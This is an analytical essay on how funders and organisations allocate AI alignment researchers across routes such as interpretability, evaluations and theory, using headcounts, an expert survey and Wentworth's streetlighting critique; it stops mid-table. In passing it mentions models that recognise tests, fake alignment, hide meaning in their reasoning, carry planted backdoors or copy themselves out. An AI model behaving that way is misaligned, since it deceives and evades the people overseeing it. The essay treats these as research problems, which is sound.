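# How to allocate alignment researchers and their training when the solution is uncertain

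## The allocation problem and the people it concerns

Alignment research is the attempt to get artificial intelligence (AI) systems to pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people overseeing them. Nobody has yet shown a method that will do this reliably for systems well beyond human ability. Researchers are following several lines of work at once, and some will probably fail. Research organisations, funders and training programmes still have to decide which lines to staff and with whom, which is the allocation problem. Any young science faces a similar problem, but alignment has between several hundred and a few thousand researchers, depending on who is counted, and the work may have a deadline, though nobody knows when it is.

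### Alignment, routes and prerequisite skills

Writers define "alignment" differently enough to affect how researchers should be allocated. A footnote in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, lists six definitions. In 2018, Paul Christiano defined an aligned system as one that is trying to do what its operator wants. Joe Carlsmith's 2022 definition is far stricter, requiring that the system's objectives produce no unintended behaviour on any physically possible input. A team pursuing Christiano's kind of alignment can learn a lot by testing the model it has. A team pursuing Carlsmith's kind has more reason to look for proofs or an understanding of the model's inner workings, because nobody can test every possible input.

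Alignment in either sense is different from good conduct. In an example from Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, an AI system that runs a phishing campaign for a scammer is aligned with its user. Alignment is also narrower than "AI safety", which includes misuse by criminals and much else. Most headcounts cover AI safety as a whole.

A route is a line of research that, if it succeeded, would solve alignment or a necessary part of it. Researchers more often say "agenda", and the boundaries between agendas are blurry. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety*, a yearly catalogue of the field, explains under *Methodology* that an agenda may be held together by similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Its examples range from the work on circuits at the AI company Anthropic, which has a clear direction, to "iterative alignment",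 the routine work of adjusting a model by optimising its outputs, which is enormous and has no leader. A funder can back the circuits work by backing a team, but can't back iterative alignment that way.

A prerequisite skill is one that someone needs before they can contribute to a given route. Anthropic was advertising for alignment researchers at $350,000 to $500,000 a year in October 2026, according to *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들*, a report on hiring in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. One sample project was to train a model to defeat a safety technique and then measure how well existing defences held up. This requires someone who can train and test large models. Proving what training can and cannot guarantee requires learning theory or complexity theory, which most engineers never study.

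### One decision after another

A funder allocates researchers by ranking the research routes, choosing which skills to build, placing people, and revising these decisions after learning from what they find. Suppose a funder with money for twenty researchers thinks mathematical theory is the most promising route and interpretability, the study of a model's internals, is the next best. This ranking, whether it comes from scores or from argument, only puts the routes in order. If just five available people have the mathematics, the funder can pay to train others for two years, or hire fifteen engineers who could start on interpretability next month. Before the trainees finish, the interpretability team may report that its main method fails, or AI systems may take over enough of the proving that the theory route needs fewer people. Either development would change the ranking after the funder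 had chosen the trainees' skills to fit the old one.

So the choice of skills comes early, when the ranking of routes is least certain, and it is slow to undo. A placement is easier to change, at least for someone whose skills carry over to another route.

### Who decides

Nobody allocates researchers across the field as a whole. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide who works on their safety teams, how much computing power those teams get and which outsiders see the models' internals. They can also reverse these decisions quickly. In 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team and promised safety research 20% of its computing power. It dissolved the team within a year, according to *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a Bloomberg column in Mint.

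Companies also influence what outside researchers work on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) describes a programme running from September 2026 to February 2027. OpenAI chose its priority areas, which include safety evaluation and the oversight of AI agents. Fellows get mentors, a stipend and credits for using the company's models, but no access to its internal systems. According to Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026*, Anthropic's fellows get about $15,000 a month for computing and work mainly with open-source models and public interfaces. Research that depends on a company's unreleased models is therefore largely limited to that company's own staff.

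Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, hire their own researchers and test companies' models. Governments also bring people together to agree on priorities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports the result of one such meeting, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Laboratories don't have to follow its advice. Nonprofits tend to choose an approach and hire for it, as METR and Apollo Research have done with evaluations. In universities, a professor chooses the group's topics, and doctoral students spend years learning the skills those topics require.

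Funders choose among all of these. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Training programmes such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with established researchers, choose who enters and what they work on first. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* treats each project a programme offers as a bet on where to train the next researchers. These early choices may matter a good deal. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that when Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field, over 60% named a specific training or community-building project among the main influences on their path. However, Coefficient Giving funds projects of this kind, and its survey could not include the people they had failed to attract.

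### Six families of routes

Most current technical work falls into one of six families, with plenty of overlap.

- Training methods shape a model's behaviour as developers build it, through the choice of data, through rewards for some outputs over others, or through written principles. Success would be a recipe that gives a model the intended aims and goes on working as models grow more capable.
- Interpretability looks inside a trained network to work out what its internal patterns represent. Success would let researchers find a hidden aim, or catch a lie, before the model acted on it.
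- Oversight of stronger systems by weaker ones, or "scalable oversight", looks for ways in which people, or AI systems they already trust, can judge work they could not have done themselves; in one version two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. Success would be a judge who catches bad work from a much abler system.
- Evaluations measure what a model can do and what it tends to do, including whether it tries to deceive its testers. Success would be a test that exposes a dangerous model before release, even when the model can tell that it is a test.
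- Mathematical theory tries to define notions such as "agent" and "goal" exactly, and to prove what a training process must produce. Success would be a theorem whose assumptions hold for the systems that companies actually build.
- Using AI to do the research means building a system that can carry out alignment work as well as human researchers can. Success would be a system whose results people have good grounds to trust.

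Some researchers have lately taken the most comfort from training methods. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job in December 2025 because he thought current strategies would be enough. The following month David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even with no further progress on alignment. The case for optimism is that language models pick up a working grasp of human values from the text they learn on, and that they improve in small enough steps for developers to correct mistakes as they go. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the problem, still fears that there is too little time for such corrections. The optimistic case also depends on many premises. *Inoculation prompting* (2025), an entry in Shallow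 Review of Technical AI Safety, lists more than ten assumptions for a method that deliberately prompts mild misbehaviour during training so that it does not spread. They include that progress stays smooth and that a model will find it hard to deceive people at the first attempt.

Interpretability has had more setbacks. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a September 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how researchers found in 2023 that combinations of neurons, rather than single ones, represented concepts, and funding grew rapidly. By 2024–2025, according to the essay, separate teams mapping the same model were getting different maps, and lie detectors built on the maps generally did no better than simpler tools. Part of the field has since adopted more modest goals. The approach described in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's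 *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) gives up on complete reverse-engineering and applies light tools to specific problems such as detecting hidden goals. A planner who ranked "interpretability" in 2023 and again in 2026 would therefore have been ranking rather different kinds of research.

Evaluators face models that can recognise when they are being tested. Casper and Mindermann call behaviour that undermines control a major practical obstacle to safety testing today, and they prioritise tests that withstand it. They also warn that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, which human operators struggle to check. The same worry applies to the plan to hand alignment research to AI. According to Transformer, Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team and now leads alignment science at Anthropic, has called building a trustworthy AI researcher about as good as the human ones a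 "much easier" task than aligning systems smarter than people. But the other five families still need people to establish that the first such AI researcher deserves trust.

### How many people, and on what

The usual headcount, which 80,000 Hours also uses, is Stephen McAleese's. In 2025 he found 68 active organisations doing technical AI safety research, with about 620 full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person working full time. He estimated roughly another 500 FTEs in non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy. He searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, looked at each one's website, LinkedIn presence and publications, and then made what he calls an intuitive guess.

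A curve fitted to McAleese's data gives growth of 21% a year in technical staff, which is probably too low. He assigned each organisation its 2025 headcount for every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010, and these inflated early figures flatten the curve. His estimates rose from about 300 technical FTEs in 2022 to 600 in 2025, or 26% a year, although the later list also includes organisations he had missed before.

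Adding up the active organisations in his list by category gives this spread:

| Category in McAleese's list | FTEs | Largest entries |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 210 | Apart Research (50, over two entries), Google DeepMind (30) |
| Interpretability | 122 | Anthropic (40), Goodfire (29), Transluce (15) |
| Evaluations | 100 | UK AI Security Institute (50), METR (31), Apollo Research (19) |
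| Language-model safety | 82 | OpenAI (15), three university groups (10 each) |
| Reinforcement-learning safety | 29 | David Krueger's group (15), Center for Human-Compatible AI (10) |
| Mathematical theory | 13 | Dovetail Research (5), Alignment Research Center (4) |
| Everything else | 68 | Security, control, multi-agent work and others |

The rows add up to 624, a few more than McAleese's stated total, and Apart Research was listed twice by mistake. A bigger problem for planning is that each organisation has only one category. All 40 people at Anthropic count under interpretability, though the company's fellowship alone also covers scalable oversight and adversarial robustness. Scalable oversight has no row of its own because McAleese put it under miscellaneous. Any reasonable re-sorting would still leave a gap between interpretability and theory, which have 82 and 13 people even without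 Anthropic.

Most readers of the count thought it was too low. One, an academic, pointed out that it covers only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, so it leaves out university researchers and others who do the same work under another name. The list had few Chinese institutes. Another reader noticed that McAleese always revised past years upwards, and inferred that the true number might be 50–100% higher, between about 930 and 1,240. The count also includes some people at safety organisations who don't do safety research, but the academic expected the omissions to outweigh this. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* likewise calls the combined total of 1,100 a possible undercount, and guesses that a few thousand people work on the most important risks from advanced AI.

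The *Shallow Review* surveys the field through its publications. The 2025 edition covers the twelve months to 30 November 2025. Its compilers gathered papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, everything by about 120 known researchers, and posts from the field's main forums. They sorted more than 3,000 candidate links with help from language models, kept about 800, and divided them among about 70 agendas, spending around two hours on each. They left out misuse, policy and unpublished work, and they acknowledge in *Methodology* that they mostly capture problems that people can already write papers about. The review is therefore most likely to miss early-stage approaches, which a planner might most want to know about.

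The review's estimate for iterative alignment alone is more than 500 FTEs "in some sense", mostly in the teams at large companies that refine models after initial training. McAleese counts only 90 technical FTEs in total at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. Adding the 500 to his 620 would count some of those 90 twice. It would also include engineers whose main job is to make a product pleasant and useful. Whether their work is alignment research depends on how well one thinks today's training methods will work on more capable models. Adding up the review's estimates for each agenda is also unsafe, because the same person can appear under several.

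Counts from 2026 are partial. In March the London data firm Glass.ai searched public profiles and found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. The firm included security staff, temporary fellows and people who report bugs for rewards. It found 119 at Anthropic, three times McAleese's figure, but Anthropic told the columnist in Mint that even this "materially understates" the number. None of the companies would supply its own count. LinkedIn data in Segye Ilbo show that demand for AI safety hires rose 91% in a year, but not how many people employers hired.

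The fastest-growing group may be people in training. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate from Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support newcomers, that programmes will train around 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026, compared with about 300 in non-research roles. If every research fellowship were full-time and lasted four months, as Anthropic's does, the fellows would do about 670 person-years of work, more than McAleese's technical count for 2025. Fellows need supervision and many are beginners, so they get less done per hour than established researchers. Even so, the programmes and mentors who pick the fellows' projects may now direct about as many research hours as all the organisations on his list.

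## Ranking the routes

Planners can rank research routes in two main ways. They can score every route on the same few factors, or they can start from the disaster they fear, identify the obstacle any solution would have to overcome, and favor work on that obstacle. The two rankings differ most for hard problems, because scoring counts difficulty against a route and working backwards mostly doesn't.

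### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Scoring normally uses three factors. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the problem that a route addresses. Tractability is how much progress extra work is likely to buy, and neglectedness is how little work the route gets already. In the exact version of the method each factor is a ratio, and the units cancel when a planner multiplies them:

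(good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in staff) × (percentage increase in staff ÷ one extra researcher) = good done ÷ one extra researcher

The result is the marginal return, which is what someone with one more person to place wants to know.

McAleese's headcount gives the third ratio for two routes. One more researcher would add 0.8% to the 122 FTEs in interpretability and 7.7% to the 13 in mathematical theory. Anyone who would still put that person in interpretability must think that importance times tractability is more than nine times as high there, which is quite possible. This comparison assumes logarithmic returns, because it treats a route's tractability as the same whatever the route's size. That assumption may be wrong for a very small route.

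To judge importance, a planner needs a threat model, which is an account of how AI might cause harm, how likely that is, and how much of the harm the route would prevent. Interpretability matters a lot if the main danger is a model with a hidden aim, and much less if it is a criminal using an obedient model. To judge tractability, the planner has to forecast research progress, and a route that has never succeeded has no record to forecast from. Neglectedness can be estimated by counting the researchers on each route, but McAleese's count misses many university researchers. The ranking would stay the same if the missing people were divided evenly among the routes, but if universities have proportionally more theorists, theory is less neglected than it appears from this count.

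### What 53 specialists thought

Other overviews of the field describe its research areas without ranking them. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), a project of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asked specialists to score 105 areas in 20 categories. It covered "reliability and security", which is broader than alignment and includes data centres, privacy and fairness.

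Specialists rated their agreement with two statements about research areas, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving an area's core challenges and putting the solutions to use would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that about $10 million in extra funding over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied an area's two average ratings to get its "promise", which can't exceed 25.

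They did not ask about neglectedness, but the tractability question partly captures it because it concerns an additional sum of money, not a percentage increase. The same $10 million should go further in an area with almost no funding, so a separate neglectedness score would have counted this effect twice. However, the question only works if raters know roughly how much each area already receives.

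O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, beginning with first authors on papers chosen as examples of each area. About one in ten took part, between December 2024 and March 2025. Of those who described themselves, roughly half were academics, most of the others worked in industry or nonprofits, and only one worked mainly for a government. Each participant chose the categories they knew and rated areas within them, and each area got 5.2 assessments on average. The team dropped 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either factor, including everything under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, as well as evaluations of whether AI can automate AI research. Those evaluations matter a good deal to anyone planning to hand alignment research to AI.

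These are the ten highest of the 76 areas that remained, with the number of raters in brackets:

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
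| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Evaluations of cyberattack ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Detecting unmeasured or hidden abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| Metrics and evaluations for groups of AI agents | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
| Security of groups of AI agents | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
| Quantifying cyber threats from advanced abilities | 4.25 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 18.06 |
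| Managing conflicts between different values | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) | 18.00 |

Six of the ten concern evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Mathematical routes ranked low. Decision theory came 53rd, and embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, came 59th. The three lowest-ranked routes concern general theory about why deep learning works.

The order within the top ten means little, since six of the entries have only three or four ratings for importance. If one of the three people who gave the first area a 5 had given it a 3, its score would have dropped to 18.42 and it would have ranked sixth. The broad preference for evaluation is better supported, because sixteen people rated the importance of detecting hidden abilities, more than for any other area, and at least fourteen rated evaluation methodology, which came 14th.

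O'Brien and colleagues also picked out areas that raters thought highly important but hard to advance with $10 million in two years. Their summary counts eight:

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Rank by promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and hardening of interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 | 44 |
| Supply-chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 | 3.00 | 41 |
| How language models reason, and the limits of their reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 | 12 |
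| Preventing a model from copying itself out | 4.00 | 2.75 | 58 |
| Security of model weights and keys | 4.50 | 3.25 | 31 |
| Confidential computing and isolated environments | 4.57 | 3.43 | 23 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 | 52 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 39 |

Their full table adds a ninth, iterated distillation and amplification, in which weaker AI systems help to train stronger ones by breaking hard tasks into easier parts. The summary calls these areas "not tractable", which is too strong for most of them, since a 3 is a neutral answer and only two areas scored below it. The team's list of the fifteen most promising areas also includes the study of how models reason, although they meant that list for areas averaging at least 4 on both factors.

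O'Brien and colleagues recommend coordinated programmes for the security areas, lasting two to five years and costing more than $10 million. A funder who read only the promise column would have missed most of these areas.

### What the multiplication hides

The survey only partly supports the suspicion that multiplying by tractability pushes safe, easy work to the top. Ranking its areas by importance alone brings five new ones into the top ten: three in security engineering, one on the safety of interacting AI agents, and one on how models reason. None is alignment theory, which these raters thought less important as well as less tractable. Easy work that they thought unimportant still ranked low. Retrieval-augmented pre-training, in which a model looks things up while it learns, scored 3.75 for tractability but 2.60 for importance, and came 66th.

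The scale also distorts the ranking, because raters can only say how strongly they agree that an area would "significantly" reduce risk. An area that would halve the risk and one that would reduce it slightly can both get a 5. Suppose route A would remove half of all catastrophic risk if it worked, and $10 million buys a 1% chance of that. Route B would remove 2% of the risk, and the same money buys a 20% chance. The expected reduction is 0.5% for A and 0.4% for B. A reasonable rater might give A a 5 for importance and a 2 for tractability, and B a 4 and a 5. Multiplying the ratings gives A 10 and B 20, though A is the slightly better buy. The threshold of 100 deaths adds to the distortion, because work that matters only against human extinction gets no more credit than work that prevents a large accident.

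Averages also hide differences that matter to a funder. Access control and "building verifiable and robust AI architectures" both have a promise of 13.06. On average, the four people who rated access control thought it very important and hard to advance. The twelve who rated verifiable architectures, which include systems designed so that people can prove they are safe, disagreed more than the raters of any other area. Their tractability ratings had a variance of 2.97, a standard deviation of about 1.7 on a five-point scale, so many of the ratings must have been near the two ends and few near the average of 3.33. A funder looking for long shots would want to hear from the enthusiasts and ask the other raters what the enthusiasts have missed.

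Part of this is avoidable. Suppose half the raters give an area 5 on both scales and the other half give it 1 on both. Each scale averages 3, so the product is 9, the same as if everyone had given it 3 on both. Multiplying each person's ratings before averaging gives 13 for the area raters disagree on and 9 for the one they agree on.

The five areas with the least disagreement all concern evaluation, monitoring or detection, and all five rank in the top fifteen. This is partly arithmetic, because on a scale that stops at 5, an area cannot average well above 4 if many people rate it low. But O'Brien and colleagues also observe that these areas tend to have well-defined objectives. People agree more easily on work with a clear description and endpoint, so the method probably favours such work somewhat.

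The areas are also harder to compare than a single ranked list suggests, because different people rated them. Specialists in cyber evaluations rated cyber evaluations, and people who knew the theory rated theory, so a field with more generous raters would score higher. All but one of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable. O'Brien and colleagues took this as a sign of broad optimism, but it is also what one would expect if people favored their own subjects. The team couldn't check for that bias because the survey was anonymous.

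The ratings don't establish the team's conclusion that dangerous-capability evaluations are still short of money, since nobody rated neglectedness. Of the 31 respondents who favoured such work, five wrote that a lack of funding for top talent was the main bottleneck. But evaluations were already one of the larger categories in McAleese's headcount, and O'Brien and colleagues themselves mention $25 million in grants for testing AI agents on realistic tasks.

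The ranking also covers only the research directions on the survey's list. Respondents suggested 16 others, and new problems emerged after the survey closed in early 2025, some of them with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Keeping the factors apart avoids some of these difficulties. *Introducing AI Security Priorities* presents a 2026 exercise that the security company Irregular carried out with the research institute RAND and others, with advice from more than 20 experts. It lists the ten most important priorities and, separately, the ten most cost-effective. Shared resources, assessment protocols and incident response did best on cost-effectiveness. The most important priorities tended to need government action or deep technical research, for example on making confidential computing (which protects data while a computer is processing it) widely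 usable, and many were among the hardest to carry out. With two lists, readers can make the trade-off themselves, and a small charity may well want to make it differently from a government.

### Working backwards from the bottleneck

A planner who works backwards first picks a threat, such as a system much more capable than its overseers that can interfere with the sensors and reports they rely on. The system may have information showing that a reading is false when its overseers do not. Any plan that depends on human judgement then needs a way to get that information from the system, a problem researchers call eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). If every workable plan has to solve ELK, it is a bottleneck, and progress on other problems won't be enough, however fast it is.

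John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) argues that most alignment researchers are not working on any such bottleneck. Wentworth, who works on alignment theory, compares them to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He calls the habit "streetlighting" and attributes it mainly to selection.

In his example, two new researchers each get a few months of support. Alice works on ELK and understands it better by the end, but she sees that she has made no progress and moves to policy-related work. Bob works on debate, the version of scalable oversight in which AI systems argue before a judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Everybody can see that he has produced something, even though nobody can easily measure what it has done for humanity's survival. When this happens with many researchers,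 the field fills with tractable projects.

Wentworth himself notes that people would also crowd into the tractable projects if those were the right ones. His selection story explains why a route is crowded, but not whether it is any good. To judge that, he relies on detailed criticisms of particular plans, which he links to but doesn't repeat.

Wentworth adds a psychological explanation. A third researcher, Carol, notices that a system could tamper with its sensors and wonders whether anyone could solve ELK without trusting them. She can't see where to start, and within seconds she returns to an easier version of the problem. She justifies the switch afterwards, perhaps by saying that the easier version is useful marginal progress, or that it will help with near-term AI systems, which can then solve the rest. Wentworth suspects that companies make a similar choice. The head of a lab that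 wants to build advanced AI first will tend to adopt the safety theory that allows the lab to continue.

His remedy is to recruit people who can find a way to start on the hard problems. He thinks this requires about the level of a physicist with a doctorate, blames university clubs for bringing in less prepared students, and wants the new recruits to form their own community.

Wentworth's distrust of visible progress goes back to an earlier essay, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. In one of its examples, a software executive tries to improve a product by reducing the number of reported errors. The developers make the program fail without an error message. Reported errors fall, but customers have the same problems as before, and later more of them, because nobody now sees what needs fixing. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method that rewards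 a model for outputs people judge to be good, works the same way. It teaches a model to produce what looks good, even when something is wrong that the person can't see. If he is right, a team could record steady improvement on the problem it was failing to solve.

Many researchers answer that they never expected to solve alignment alone, and that their work is one useful part of a larger solution. Wentworth has since replied that this is harder than they realise, because a part has to fit the whole and nobody yet knows what the whole looks like. For instance, a lie detector built for today's language models contributes to a later solution only if later systems still represent information in a form it can read. Wentworth thinks few of these researchers have worked out what requirements their part would have to meet. He also expects that progress on the smaller problems of one paradigm, or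 general way of building AI, will usually not carry over to whatever paradigm solves the central problem.

### The case for working where there is light

Later reviews of Wentworth's essay were divided. One reviewer argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is researchers correctly prioritising tractable problems. The reviewer also said that Wentworth got verifiable facts wrong, including the technical background of people in the MATS training programme, and was mostly complaining that others don't share his taste for physics-like approaches. Another reviewer found the account of flinching insightful but disagreed that good research has to start from the central problem. This reviewer thought that curiosity and well-developed research taste, the ability to pick promising questions, can produce excellent alignment work without a plan for solving the whole problem.

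A more substantial reply is that researchers need experiments to find the bottleneck. Nobody has proved that ELK or debate can't work. The theoretical objections mostly concern the worst case, and a problem with no general solution can still have good solutions in the cases that matter. For example, no known fast method always solves the travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, but there are fast methods for restricted versions. Alice may therefore have given up too early. If Akbir Khan and colleagues had taken the objections to debate as final, they wouldn't have run the experiments in which debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers.

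That result is progress on debate, but it doesn't settle the dispute. The experimenters knew the right answers, so they could see when debate had helped, whereas Wentworth worries about questions whose answers nobody can check.

Critics also draw on the history of AI. Some older specialists in language processing were confident that meaning was the real problem and that neural networks, which they said learned only surface patterns, had made no progress on it. The networks improved anyway. String theory is a bad precedent for theory without experiments, since physicists still dispute its value after decades of mathematics. These analogies give some reason to distrust any account of the central problem that hasn't been tested, but they don't show that alignment will go the way language processing did.

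Other critics accept that today's methods may fail on far more capable systems, but argue that less capable systems matter first. The first AI systems able to do alignment research may resemble current ones, and a patchwork of current methods might make them trustworthy enough to work on aligning their successors. Jan Leike considers this the easier plan. One commenter on Wentworth's essay guessed that careful use of current methods, with extensive experiments, could bring the risk in handing over to superhuman AI down to perhaps 25%, and possibly much lower.

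Wentworth thinks this hides the hard part. An AI researcher might produce what he calls "slop", work that looks right on a quick reading but isn't. To hand over safely, people would need to be able to recognise slop and have some assurance that the system's successors, and their successors, would stay aligned. In his view, these two problems are the core of aligning superintelligence, so the handover doesn't avoid the hard part. His opponent replied that people might not need to verify the research itself, because they could decide whether to trust the system by examining its judgement on other matters.

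Both sides' rankings depend on how much present systems can teach us about future ones. If success on today's models fully predicted success on tomorrow's, alignment would be ordinary engineering and planners should follow the results, whereas if it predicted nothing, they could only reason backwards. Most researchers hold a view between these extremes, and for them experiments can also test whether a claimed bottleneck is real. A team could measure whether models tamper with their sensors when they have the chance, and whether existing methods reveal it. If models of several sizes clearly did not tamper, that would be a reason to rank ELK lower, but not to drop it.

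### How funders choose

Funders' rankings combine the two methods with a lot of judgement about what they can assess. The *Request for Proposals* (2025) from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million over five months for technical safety work in 21 areas. Without scoring the areas, it starred eight that the funder was especially keen to fund and marked with a dagger three that had a high bar for funding, advising applicants to avoid those three if they had a choice.

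Four of the stars went to adversarial work, in which one team tries to make a model behave safely and another tries to break it. Examples are searching for inputs that lead an AI agent to pursue goals its developers tried to rule out, and planting hidden misbehaviour in a model to see whether standard methods remove it. Two went to research on models that pretend to be aligned and models that hide meaning in their written reasoning. The remaining stars went to practical uses of interpretability and estimating the probability of very rare misbehaviour. The daggers went to more transparent kinds of model, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and "moonshots" (entirely new plans for aligning superintelligence).

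Open Philanthropy reached this list partly by working backwards from two threats: AI agents at about human level that had acquired goals of their own, and systems far beyond human level, against which it expected many current techniques to break down. It wrote that the second threat seemed to require fundamental research, yet two of the three areas marked with a dagger address that threat quite directly. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because the starred work on rare misbehaviour serves the same purpose and a strong proposal can still clear a high bar. But the funder also acknowledged that its list leaned towards areas its grant evaluators knew, which were not necessarily the most important ones. An evaluator can probably tell a good proposal about hidden misbehaviour from a bad one more reliably than a good moonshot from a bad one. If so, part of the selection that Wentworth describes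 happens before any researcher starts work.

The starred areas only partly match O'Brien and colleagues' ranking. Both favour research on deceptive models, and control methods for untrusted models got a star and came 15th in the survey. But survey respondents ranked defences against "jailbreaks", inputs that get round a model's safety training, 51st, and defences against poisoned data and hidden triggers 36th. These rankings are not directly comparable with the stars, because the survey covered defences and Open Philanthropy mainly wanted attacks that expose weaknesses. Evaluations of biological and cyber abilities ranked near the top of the survey but were not among the 21 areas, though the funder had a separate call for capability evaluations. A student choosing a specialism in early 2025 could have got fairly different advice from the two documents.

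Coefficient Giving's staff also use the three standard factors, but they write their assessments in prose. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, which describes a placement with the funder, the work includes writing up the importance, neglectedness and tractability of possible grants and interviewing outside experts about them. Unlike an average, a written assessment can record that the experts fall into two camps and explain why.

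Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, set broader terms in its *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*. It invited research on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of the most advanced systems, and offered either up to $1 million or $1 million to $5 million and more for projects of one to three years. Open Philanthropy had expected single projects to last between six months and two years. These periods are close to the two years in O'Brien and colleagues' tractability question. A theory that takes ten years to develop would need a series of such grants or general support for an institute, and each renewal is easier to get for researchers with results to show.

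AE Studio, a software consultancy that also does alignment research, gives neglectedness much more weight. In its December 2023 agenda, the "neglected approaches" approach, it argued that the field had explored only a small part of the plausible ideas. It therefore set out to try several unpopular ones rather than join a crowded route. One of them, self-other overlap, trains a model to represent itself and others in similar ways, on the theory that deceiving someone depends on representing the two differently.

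One extra researcher can make a large difference to a neglected idea, and a quick experiment may be enough to show whether it deserves more work. But an idea may have few researchers either because everyone overlooked it or because several people examined it and dropped it. Before counting neglect in an idea's favour, a planner should find out whether anyone has tried it and why they stopped. Researchers seldom publish the reason, so the planner may have to ask them directly.

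### Eliciting latent knowledge, scored both ways

In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, eight specialists rated ELK 4.25 for importance and 3.25 for tractability. Its promise score of 13.81 put it 39th of 76. Ten specialists rated debate 4.10 for importance and 3.50 for tractability, and its promise score of 14.35 put it 32nd. A funder going by promise would favor debate slightly over ELK, and a long list of evaluations over both. Wentworth would rank ELK above debate, since he treats ELK as a probable bottleneck and thinks work like Bob's on debate doesn't help with any bottleneck.

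Both verdicts treat ELK as important and hard, but they differ over how much its difficulty should count against it. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there is a 5% chance that somebody solves ELK in time, and a separate 40% chance that everything else alignment needs will work. If every solution requires ELK, the overall chance of success is 5% of 40%, or 2%. A grant that raises the ELK figure from 5% to 7% lifts the overall chance to 2.8%. Spent on everything else, the same grant might raise 40% to 50%, which would lift the overall chance to only 2.5%. The grant therefore does more good when spent on ELK, even though it raises the ELK figure by only 2 percentage points instead of 10.

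Suppose the planner thinks there is a 50% chance that ELK is necessary, and that otherwise the rest will be enough. The overall chance of success starts at 21%. The ELK grant raises it to 21.4%, while spending on everything else raises it to about 26%. With these figures, the ELK grant is the better choice only if the planner is more than 97% sure that ELK is necessary.

If the grant could pay for better researchers, with a real foothold on the problem, who raised the chance of solving ELK from 5% to 15%, the planner would need to be only about 74% sure. This supports Wentworth's emphasis on whom to recruit. It also means that a funder who ranks ELK low in general could still reasonably fund a particular person with a good idea for it. Someone who expects many different solutions to alignment to work, as some of Wentworth's critics do, would have a confidence well below either figure and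 would assign most researchers to the other routes.

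## Splitting researchers among several routes

Assigning every researcher to the best-ranked route is usually a mistake, because the thirtieth person on one route tends to add much less than the first person on another. How widely to spread people depends on whether alignment needs one route to succeed or several, and on whether the routes would fail for the same reasons.

### When one success is enough

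Suppose that any one successful route would solve alignment, and that each route's success is independent of the others'. Write p_i(n_i) for the chance that route i succeeds when n_i people work on it. The field fails only if every route fails, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − ∏(1 − p_i(n_i))

where ∏ is the instruction to multiply together the terms for all the routes. People are well placed when moving any one of them to another route would not raise this figure.

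Take an invented example with thirty researchers and three routes, A, B and C. Let each route's chance of success be

p_i(n) = q_i(1 − e^(−n/10))

Here q_i, the chance that route i would succeed with unlimited staff, is 0.3 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for C. The bracket is the fraction of q_i that a route reaches with n people. It is 63% with ten people, 86% with twenty and 95% with thirty, so each additional person adds less than the one before.

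| People on A, B and C | Chance of at least one success |
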